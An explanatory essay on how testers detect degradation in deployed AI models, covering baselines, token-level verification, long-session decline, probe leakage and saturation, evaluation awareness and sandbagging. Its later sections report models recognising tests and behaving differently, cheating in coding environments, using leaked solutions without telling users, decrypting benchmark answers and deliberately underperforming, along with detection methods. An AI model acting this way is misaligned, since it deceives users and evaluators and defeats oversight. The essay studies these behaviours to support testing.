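| Open weights, run locally | The published weights on the tester's own machine | Anyone with enough computing power | The provider uses other weights, lower precision or different software |
| A developer's stored snapshot | The frozen weights on a reference serving stack | The developer and any auditors it admits | A fault or change in the live serving stack or harness |
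| A dated endpoint | The endpoint's own earlier answers | Any customer who kept a record | Something behind the name has changed |
| A product that changes under one name | The product's recent scores | Any customer | A fault, an intended update or both |
| A system that keeps memories or undergoes retraining | A saved copy of the whole system, or the same model with an empty memory | The operator | The effect of what the system has accumulated, good or bad |

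If a model's weights are open, the published model can usually serve as the baseline, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun the comparison. Hosted versions can differ greatly from the reference. *DiFR* reports that when Moonshot AI evaluated companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called tools.

A developer can do the same with a closed model, and can also find the cause by changing one component at a time. For example, Anthropic compared the same model with and without its brevity instruction and found that the instruction lowered scores by 3%. Customers have to trust the developer's report of such results.

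An outsider using a dated endpoint has only the model's earlier answers as a baseline. The date suggests that the weights will stay fixed, but the provider can still change the serving stack. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT for users in this position, and their list of possible changes includes fine-tuning, lower precision, a new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), compiler optimizations and routing errors. The earlier answers may themselves be faulty. A customer who started recording Claude Sonnet 4 on August 31, 2025, when the misrouting peaked, would have included bad answers in the baseline, and the repair a few days later might then have set off the alarm.

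The sceptic's case is strongest for products that keep one name while their developers deliberately and frequently change them. Comparing the weights would also miss some faults, such as those caused by changes to the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. A tester can use the product's behaviour over the last few weeks as a provisional baseline and look for clues about what changed. According to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection*, the site records a build identifier whenever a provider returns one, which allowed it to date two new builds to the minute.

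An AI system that keeps memories is meant to change, so an assistant that has learned its user's preferences should answer differently after a month. Comparing it with an empty-memory copy shows the effect of all its memories, while comparing it with last month's saved copy shows what the past month added. Neither copy is necessarily healthy. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) try to avoid needing a healthy reference by measuring how far each message in a conversation determines the next. But they concede that this measure has "no universal healthy value", so the tester still has to compare it with the system's own usual pattern. They have not yet tested whether it can detect a fault.

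### Checking each token against a trusted copy

A tester who has the model's weights can make a much more exact comparison than the statistical tests allow. *DiFR* describes Token-DiFR, a method that removes the randomness of sampling. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the temperature formula gives. The random number generator's starting value, called the seed, determines all these numbers, so two identical models should choose the same tokens if the provider and the tester use the same seed.

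The tester gives the trusted copy the prompt and the provider's whole answer, and the copy computes the logits at every position in a single pass. This is several times faster than writing the answer again. At each position, the tester calculates

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell$ is a logit from the trusted copy, $g$ is the shared random number, $T$ is the temperature, $\hat t$ is the token that the copy would have chosen and $t^*$ is the token that the provider returned. If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero.

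Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the shared random numbers are 0.4 and 1.1. The totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the trusted copy chooses the first token. If the provider returned the second, the gap $\delta$ is 0.3. If the second random number were 1.39 instead, the totals would be 2.40 and 2.39, and ordinary rounding on different hardware could reverse the choice, with a gap of only 0.01. Small gaps are normal, so the tester limits the influence of rare huge ones, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold from trusted runs.

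More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is running the right model. With a minor fault, more than 95% often still match, so a single answer may contain little evidence of the fault. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and typically between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. It can also detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas the rank test by Zhu and colleagues could not reliably detect them. These experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

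The tests also included a simulated sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the basic score missed the top-2 version when the threshold had to allow for several types of hardware. It also missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Both changes became detectable when the trusted copy ran on the same hardware and software as the provider.

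Even when the weights are identical, someone has to decide how much variation counts as normal. A widely used Hugging Face program for running models produced differences on the Qwen model about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. *DiFR* excludes those runs from its main baseline and lets users decide whether to accept such differences. A tester who accepted them would find it harder to detect real faults of the same size.

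Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers cannot use it to check a closed model. For open models, a tester doesn't need a shared seed if they request answers at temperature zero and check whether the provider always picked the top token. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

### What a frozen copy leaves open

A match shows that the live system is the same as the trusted copy, but both may be faulty. A workaround had masked the compiler bug behind Anthropic's dropped tokens since December 2024, so a reference copy on the same servers would have had the bug too. If both systems drop the same token, $\delta$ is zero. Running the reference on different hardware or software would reduce this risk but also raise the noise floor.

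A fault in training is even harder to find this way. A frozen copy of the sycophantic GPT-4o weights would have matched the live model, much as a sailor who is always short of sleep matches a baseline recorded on the same ship when he was equally tired. The tester needs tasks with known answers, or people's judgments of the responses, to establish that the reference is sound.

The comparison also depends on what input the trusted copy receives. Claude Code's idle-session bug deleted earlier reasoning before the text reached the model. A frozen copy given the same damaged text would have produced equally forgetful answers, so the check would have missed the bug. To find a fault in the harness, a tester also has to run the user's original actions through a trusted version of the harness.

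A model also has no setting that corresponds to being fully awake. More reasoning effort often helps, but not on every task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, at maximum effort and 88.3% at high effort. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* notes that the model did slightly worse at maximum effort than at the next setting down on two other benchmarks, Frontier-Bench and a coding index. Prompts and tools also affect the score, so nobody knows the highest score that a given set of weights could reach.

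A model's baseline need not be its best possible performance, just as a driver's baseline is only the driver's performance in an ordinary rested state. A tester who fixes the prompts, tools and effort can show that a model does worse than it used to under those conditions. The tester cannot show how far the model is from its best, or rule out that a different prompt would recover the loss.

The most practical problem is that a new version of a model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* compares models on hidden games, scored from 0 to 100.

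| Model | No extra reasoning | Medium effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

On DuelLab's benchmark, Opus 4.7 scored 8.3 points higher than Opus 4.6 without extra reasoning and 8.8 points lower at medium effort. DuelLab is a small project that uses its own benchmark, so the exact figures should be read with caution. If they are roughly right, Opus 4.6's scores can't serve as a baseline for Opus 4.7, and a tester who tried only one effort level would misjudge the upgrade.

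Trackers therefore have to start again. In March 2026, Marginlab paused degradation detection for OpenAI's Codex while it gathered a new baseline. AI Stupid Level restarts its detectors whenever it changes its tests, which brings back the ten-day wait. Shortening the wait would make the baseline less precise. B3IT's border inputs also rarely carry over to a new model.

A baseline collected after a release can include faults that arrived with the new version. A Claude Code baseline that began on the day of Opus 4.7's release would have included four days of the brevity instruction's effect, and removing the instruction would have looked like an improvement over the baseline. A developer can avoid this by running the new weights with the old harness before the release, which an outsider usually cannot do.

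### Decline within a long session

The closest parallel to fatigue is a decline in a model's performance within one long session. The weights stay the same, but the model processes a growing record of earlier messages, tool results and mistakes. The same model, given the same task in a new session, serves as the unimpaired baseline. Even an outsider testing a closed model can usually get this baseline, since any customer can open a new session.

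Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *No Reset* using two existing benchmarks: GAIA2, which tests a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone, and SWE-Bench Pro, the source of Marginlab's tasks. Each model did every task both in a fresh session and as part of a long session with up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks. The tasks and grading were identical in both.

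Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their fresh-session scores on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. However, GPT-5.4 became less consistent. Its average on the programming tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. This inconsistency somewhat resembles the lapses that the PVT counts in tired people. A tester should therefore repeat each task several times and count how often the result varies.

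In other respects, the change does not look like fatigue. All the models wrote 20% to 60% less in long sessions, and on the assistant tasks the drop began with the second task, long before the session approached the model's limit. Part of the drop came from reusing earlier work, which was often efficient but sometimes carried mistakes forward. In one session, the model wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, and the script stayed available for later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Harder tasks may account for some of that difference, because Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random.

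Training can reduce the decline. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model on isolated tasks and another on tasks within long sessions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the copy trained on isolated tasks scored 21.9 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones, while the copy trained in long sessions scored 6.0 points lower. The size of the decline may therefore change from one version of a model to the next, even if fresh-session scores do not.

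In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used fixed probes to look for changes in behavior. They copied the conversation at several points in real programming sessions, asked each copy the same questions, and then discarded it so that the probe could not affect the rest of the session. For the control, they replaced the conversation with meaningless filler of the same length.

A model that normally says it has no preferences might name Python as its favorite programming language after a long session. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from their usual assistant manner on a 3-point scale. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. It was not always degradation. The real session history made the models' tool calls more accurate when they continued the same programming task, but in ordinary chat it made them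 break formatting instructions and write longer answers.

Many measurements of long conversations lack such a close control. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on the same requests given all at once and spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the requests were spread out, mostly because results became less reliable. The models often guessed at missing details early and then stuck with the guess. This weakness comes from receiving incomplete instructions, so a fresh copy given the same incomplete instructions would have it too.

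Newer models still have this weakness. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave models access to searchable documents and found that the top scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, still lost 5.4 points on average when requests arrived in pieces. Two other benchmarks compare opening questions with follow-ups. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The follow-ups are different questions and may be harder, and the *ToolTurns* judge did not see tool results from earlier requests, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a longer session.

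A better test of that effect keeps the task fixed and changes only the surrounding text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this, with several runs at each length. It defines a model's effective context length as the longest input at which the model still meets a chosen standard. It cites a 2025 benchmark of code understanding in which nine models got substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens, although their advertised limits ranged from 128,000 to one million. The point of decline can differ between tasks and change with each new model, so this baseline too must be measured again at every release.

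If accumulated text causes the decline, removing it should help. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied models that search the web for answers to difficult questions. As failed searches accumulated, the models increasingly gave up or offered answers they were unsure of, even though much of their capacity was unused. Telling them to keep searching made almost no difference. Replacing the history with a summary raised the accuracy of one model, GLM-4.7, from 33.8% to 49.0% on a sample of 100 questions. The model also made more than twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain came from extra work that the cleared history allowed. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) found that removing old context reversed much, but not all, of the decline in 20-minute spoken conversations.

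Removing context can also do harm. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly small or older models artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances. When Mittal shortened the history, success fell faster as tasks got longer, presumably because later steps depended on that history. Accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This resembles fatigue, but it could happen without any rise in the rate of new mistakes. A model that has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers will be right 60% of the time at step 10 and 36% at step 20.

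In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that models were more likely to make an error when the conversation contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. A tester looking for something like fatigue should therefore compare long sessions with and without earlier errors.

A long session can also be an advantage. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a limit of either 200,000 or one million tokens. With the larger limit, the model scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. By contrast, all three models that Froger and colleagues tested did worse at the larger limit, probably because their history came mostly from other tasks, while the history in *EdgeBench* came from work on the same task. *SEAR* (2026), a study of models that write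 programs for robots, found that one 60-minute session beat the best of three 20-minute sessions on average for all five models. Most of the models needed more than 20 minutes to succeed for the first time, so restarting discarded useful progress.

The choice of filler text can make a model appear to decline when it hasn't. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) filled an AI agent's history with repeated copies of one bureaucratic passage, and the agent's responses to different probes became more alike. The effect disappeared with varied text, at least up to 150,000 tokens. Tanner tested only one agent, but the result is a good reason to use realistic histories.

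Some published figures on this subject are simulated rather than measured. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in groups of AI agents that had drifted from their behavior in their first 20 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, and Rath calls them projections. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath's index for identifying drifting systems includes how often people have to intervene, and the paper then lists more frequent human intervention among the effects of drift.

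## Where probes stop representing real use

Even a sound baseline is of little use if the probe misses the faults that matter to users. Driver monitors rely on the idea that alcohol and sleep loss affect brain processes also used in driving, so slow eye movements and poor driving tend to occur together. But a fault in a model can impair its performance in one language, or only on very long inputs, and leave everything else intact.

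### Uneven damage

The clearest evidence comes from quantization. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) converted four small models from 16-bit to 4-bit weights and gave them ten-option exam questions in eight languages. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the models lost, with gains as negative numbers. It omits Hindi and Yoruba, in which the original Qwen model scored below the 10% expected from guessing.

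| Language | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| Chinese | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 5.6 | −1.6 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Arabic | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Swahili | 7.1 | 7.0 |

A tester who probed only in English would have found no loss in the Qwen model, although it lost an average of 3.1 points in the other five languages. The tester also couldn't rely on one fragile language for every model, because Arabic scores fell most in the Gemma model and much less in the Qwen model. Losses also varied by subject. Averaged over all four models, scores fell by about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics and by about 3.7 in law and psychology.

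Some damage appears only with long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. One 4-bit format lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points on a test of finding facts in long multilingual texts, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points in the same format. The 8-bit formats lowered scores by less than a point on average, but one of them lowered the Llama model's score on questions about whole novels by 11.1 points, with no similar fall in its fact-finding score.

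Pruning, which deletes weights, can raise some scores while lowering others. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a pruned and retrained version. The score on hard mathematics problems fell by a third, from 19.0% to 12.7%. It stayed at about 46.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and rose from 38.5% to 46.6% on MuSR's multistep puzzles. New training can have similarly mixed effects, as GPT-4's June 2023 update did.

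Researchers disagree about whether quantization harms performance in other languages more than in English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that 3-bit weights harmed small models' predictions of non-English text two to four times as much as their predictions of English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no such disproportionate harm from a method that uses a sample text to decide which weights keep more bits. Mekala and colleagues found larger losses outside English with some 4-bit formats, but no consistent penalty for non-Latin scripts.

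Some of the reported differences may be noise. On a test of common sense, one of Soualhi's models lost 1 point on questions from native Swahili material and 11.65 points on translated ones. Those losses match 1 question out of 100 and 12 out of 103, and the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.8, so chance could explain much of the gap.

These results give little support for using a few probes to predict losses on other tasks. Even a severe fault can lower some test scores only slightly. In the experiments by Kübler and colleagues, the apparent software bug in a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B cut its score for following instructions from 89% to 13%. Its score on the GPQA science questions fell by only 5 points, because the original model's score was not far above guessing.

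To know whether users have lost anything, a tester has to try the tasks those users care about. Detecting a change takes less coverage, as Gao and colleagues showed with their Wikipedia prompts.

Spreading probes over many abilities leaves few for each. Suppose 1,000 questions cover 20 abilities, with 50 questions each, and a fault lowers the score on one ability by 20 points. The overall score falls by only 1 point, which is hard to tell from chance. Within the damaged ability, 12 answers might go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, for a p-value of 0.006. But the tester has checked 20 abilities, and correcting for that by multiplying by 20 raises the p-value to 0.13. A sensible next step is to test that ability alone with a few hundred new questions.

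### How probes go stale

A frozen model cannot learn from the test itself, but it can find the answers to fixed probes while it works, and those answers can enter the training data of its next version. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information on the web, have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub pages. It also reports that, in a few cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

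The files that come with a programming task can also contain the solution, for example in a newer release of the same package. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a test built from such tasks, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

If probes leak into a model's training data, their scores can hide a real decline in the model's ability. Suppose a model gets 70% of the probes right. Its next version gets only 60% of unseen questions right, but a quarter of the probes have leaked into its training data, and it answers all of those correctly. Its score is still 70% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%).

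Probes also lose value as models improve. The Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing exams, shows by how much. It gives the probability of a right answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. A question's information about ability is $P(1-P)$, which is highest when the chance of a right answer is 50%. Suppose $\theta$ falls by 0.5. On questions that the model used to get right half the time, its score drops from 50% to 38%, and a one-sided test with an exact baseline needs about 100 questions to detect the drop 80% of the time. On questions that it used to get right 98% of the time, the score drops only to 96.7%, and the test needs about 900.

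A probe is saturated when models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and called the result inconclusive partly because the test appeared saturated. Easy probes remain useful for detecting crude faults such as dropped tokens.

Testers usually address both leaks and saturation by rotating the questions. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers have to equate the two sets, which means putting their scores on the same scale. One way is to give both sets to a control, such as an open-weight model running on the tester's own computer.

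Suppose the control scores 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one. The deployed model scored 66% on the old set last month and 54% on the new one today. The control's log-odds, $\ln[P/(1-P)]$, fell from 0.41 to 0.08, so the new set is harder by about 0.33. Subtracting this from the deployed model's log-odds last month, 0.66, gives an expected score of about 58% on the new set. It scored 54%, so about 4 of the 12 points it lost are a real decline.

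This calculation assumes that if a question is harder for the control, it is harder for the deployed model by the same amount. Soualhi's results cast doubt on that assumption, since the Gemma and Qwen models had different strengths even before quantization. A new set with more Arabic would affect the two models differently.

Rotating probes also loses much of the precision that comes from repeating identical ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, using different questions raised the standard error from 1 point to 2.2. A tester who changes the questions therefore needs about five times as many for the same precision, plus more to cover the error in equating. Testers cannot freely rotate border inputs or the prompts used in Log Probability Tracking, because each new prompt needs its own baseline.

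A tester with a trusted copy can avoid most of this loss by giving the copy and the live system the same new questions on the same day. A tester without one could keep a secret fixed set for precision and rotate the rest. If the score on the fixed set holds steady while the score on new questions, adjusted for difficulty, falls, leakage is one likely explanation.

### When a model recognizes the test

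A model can recognize that it is taking a test even when the answers are kept secret. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it shows fairly rarely in the model's written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, but treats it as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

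Internal measurements suggest that this is common. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activations clearly indicated awareness of being evaluated in 6.8% of turns in a behavioral audit. That awareness also appeared in the output in only 0.3% of all turns, or about 1 in 23 of the clear cases. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

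Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. For its latest models, Anthropic reports the share of audit transcripts in which internal readings connect test awareness to a specific choice by the model. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's percentages come from audits of behavior, often in unusual scenarios, so they do not show how often a model would recognize a plain arithmetic question as a probe.

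A model's recognition of a probe matters most if it changes the answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that offered an easy way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used one environment, but the effect on Fable 5.2 is large.

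Other evidence is mixed on how a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which stating that it was being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and another in which such statements had little effect on open-weight reasoning models. It also describes models that became safer on benchmarks after training on documents about how evaluations work, though the models never mentioned a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when researchers altered test awareness inside models, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

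Most of this work concerns refusals, cheating and other safety-related behavior. It doesn't establish whether a model solves a different number of mathematics or coding problems when it recognizes that it is being tested.

Some comparisons with a baseline remain valid even when the model recognizes the probe. If the weights stay the same and the model recognizes the probe every time, both the baseline and the later responses show how it behaves in tests, and a fault in the serving stack can still make them differ. Recognition becomes a problem when a tester draws conclusions about ordinary use, or compares two versions that respond differently to tests. For example, a tester who used peralice's environment with the benchmark line would have greatly overestimated how much less Fable 5.2 cheats than Fable 5.1.

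Making probes look like real requests should help. Zhu and colleagues did this to keep dishonest providers from spotting an audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a comparison of 37 open-weight models whose ability to detect tests depended largely on the benchmark's format. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) suggests removing information about specific evaluations from training data, but says the case for this still rests mainly on intuition and conceptual arguments.

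### Deliberate underperformance by athletes and models

A subject who recognizes a test can also fail it on purpose. Concussion testing is a counterexample to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's article that describes strategic underperformance as untypical of people. Many athletes take a test of memory and reaction time before the season so that doctors have a baseline if they later hit their heads. An athlete who wants to return to play quickly has a reason to do badly on that first test. If a concussion would lower a true score of 90 to 80, a faked baseline of 80 would hide the drop. A driver could defeat a button-press test in the same way by responding slowly when sober.

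The main worry with AI models is that a model might hide a dangerous ability during a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would also undermine a test for degradation, because a real decline could go unnoticed against an artificially low baseline. According to CMS's summary of a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models can sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they had attempted it spontaneously. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. Neither finding rules out undetected sandbagging, and some researchers cite a 2024 experiment as evidence that frontier models had already done it spontaneously.

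Psychologists use two-option questions to test whether people are feigning impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about half right. Guessing would produce 35 or fewer correct answers out of 100 less than 0.2% of the time, so someone who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this test on three small models, using ten-option questions and telling the models to underperform deliberately. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, the scores stayed above the 10% expected from guessing.

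Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, followed it mostly by choosing options E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. On physics questions where the right answer was E, it scored 33 points higher than when it was trying to answer correctly. The first two models scored below chance only when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, and one of them then scored as low as 2.4%.

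A score below chance does not prove that a model is failing on purpose. The original Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% on Soualhi's ten-option questions in Hindi, although nobody had told it to do badly. Soualhi attributes such scores to models answering with something other than a valid letter. A tester should therefore count invalid answers separately before suspecting deliberate failure.

Cacioli suggests looking for a shift in which letters the model chooses. That would have exposed Llama 3 8B at once, but it requires a baseline recorded while the model was answering honestly, and none exists if the model has underperformed from the start. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) adds that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

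*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test of detection methods. One team trained five models, some to underperform on certain evaluations and others as decoys, and a second team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which evaluations. The models could also have harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that might cause false alarms. Anyone testing a deployed model faces the same difficulty, since odd behavior may have nothing to do with ability.

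### Looking for an involuntary response

Saccade velocity largely avoids this problem because people have little voluntary control over it. Zangemeister and colleagues say that people have none, which is slightly too strong. In *Voluntary modulation of saccadic peak velocity associated with individual differences in motivation* (2020), Muhammed, Dalmaijer and colleagues asked 18 people to make faster or slower eye movements and showed them their speed after each one. The average was 669 degrees per second when they tried to move faster and 650 when they tried to move slower, a difference of only 3%.

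If the tired driver in the earlier example had slowed the baseline by 3%, the drop would have shrunk only from 2.7 standard deviations to about 2. Catch-up saccades are also hard to control. *In pursuit of saccade awareness* found that people could reduce them slightly when told to, but did not improve with training or immediate feedback.

The closest equivalent for a model may be a one-token probability probe. A prompt like the letter "x" does not look like an exam and has no right answer to leak or withhold. Faking a baseline would require shifting the probabilities of many tokens by small, consistent amounts, which seems much harder than choosing a wrong option, though these studies did not test it.

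A prompt as short as "x" measures almost nothing about ability, so a model that underperforms only on exams could respond to it exactly as before. It may also miss faults that grow with the length of the input, like the losses that Mekala and colleagues found, and faults in the harness, like Claude Code's idle-session bug. The letter does not look like an exam, but a dishonest provider could still easily recognize it because it does not look like a customer's request.

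Internal activations offer more detail. Anthropic uses a program that describes a model's activations at a given token in words, and another copy of Claude compares these descriptions with what the model wrote. In an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, this method revealed cases in which the model treated an environment as fake and knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse. The method is valuable because a model can partly control its written reasoning, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its models most able to do so.

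There is some evidence that the activations affect behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which changing models' internal representation of test awareness changed how often they complied with harmful requests. But the descriptions may be wrong, and Anthropic mostly applied the method to transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so the results do not show how common such cases are. Customers also cannot use the method on a closed model.

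A tester with access to a model's weights can also add a little random noise to them. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes earlier work in which this sometimes improved the scores of sandbagging models, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance more than the ability. An improvement therefore suggests that the original score was too low, though the new score may still understate the model's full ability. A model whose score does not improve may still have been sandbagging.

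Neither activations nor added noise directly measures whether a model has become worse at its users' work. A developer could damage copies of a model by known amounts, then check whether changes in the activations predict worse performance on real tasks. Soualhi's results suggest doing this separately for each model and language, since the same 4-bit format lowered one model's Arabic score by 11.4 points and another's by only 2.7.
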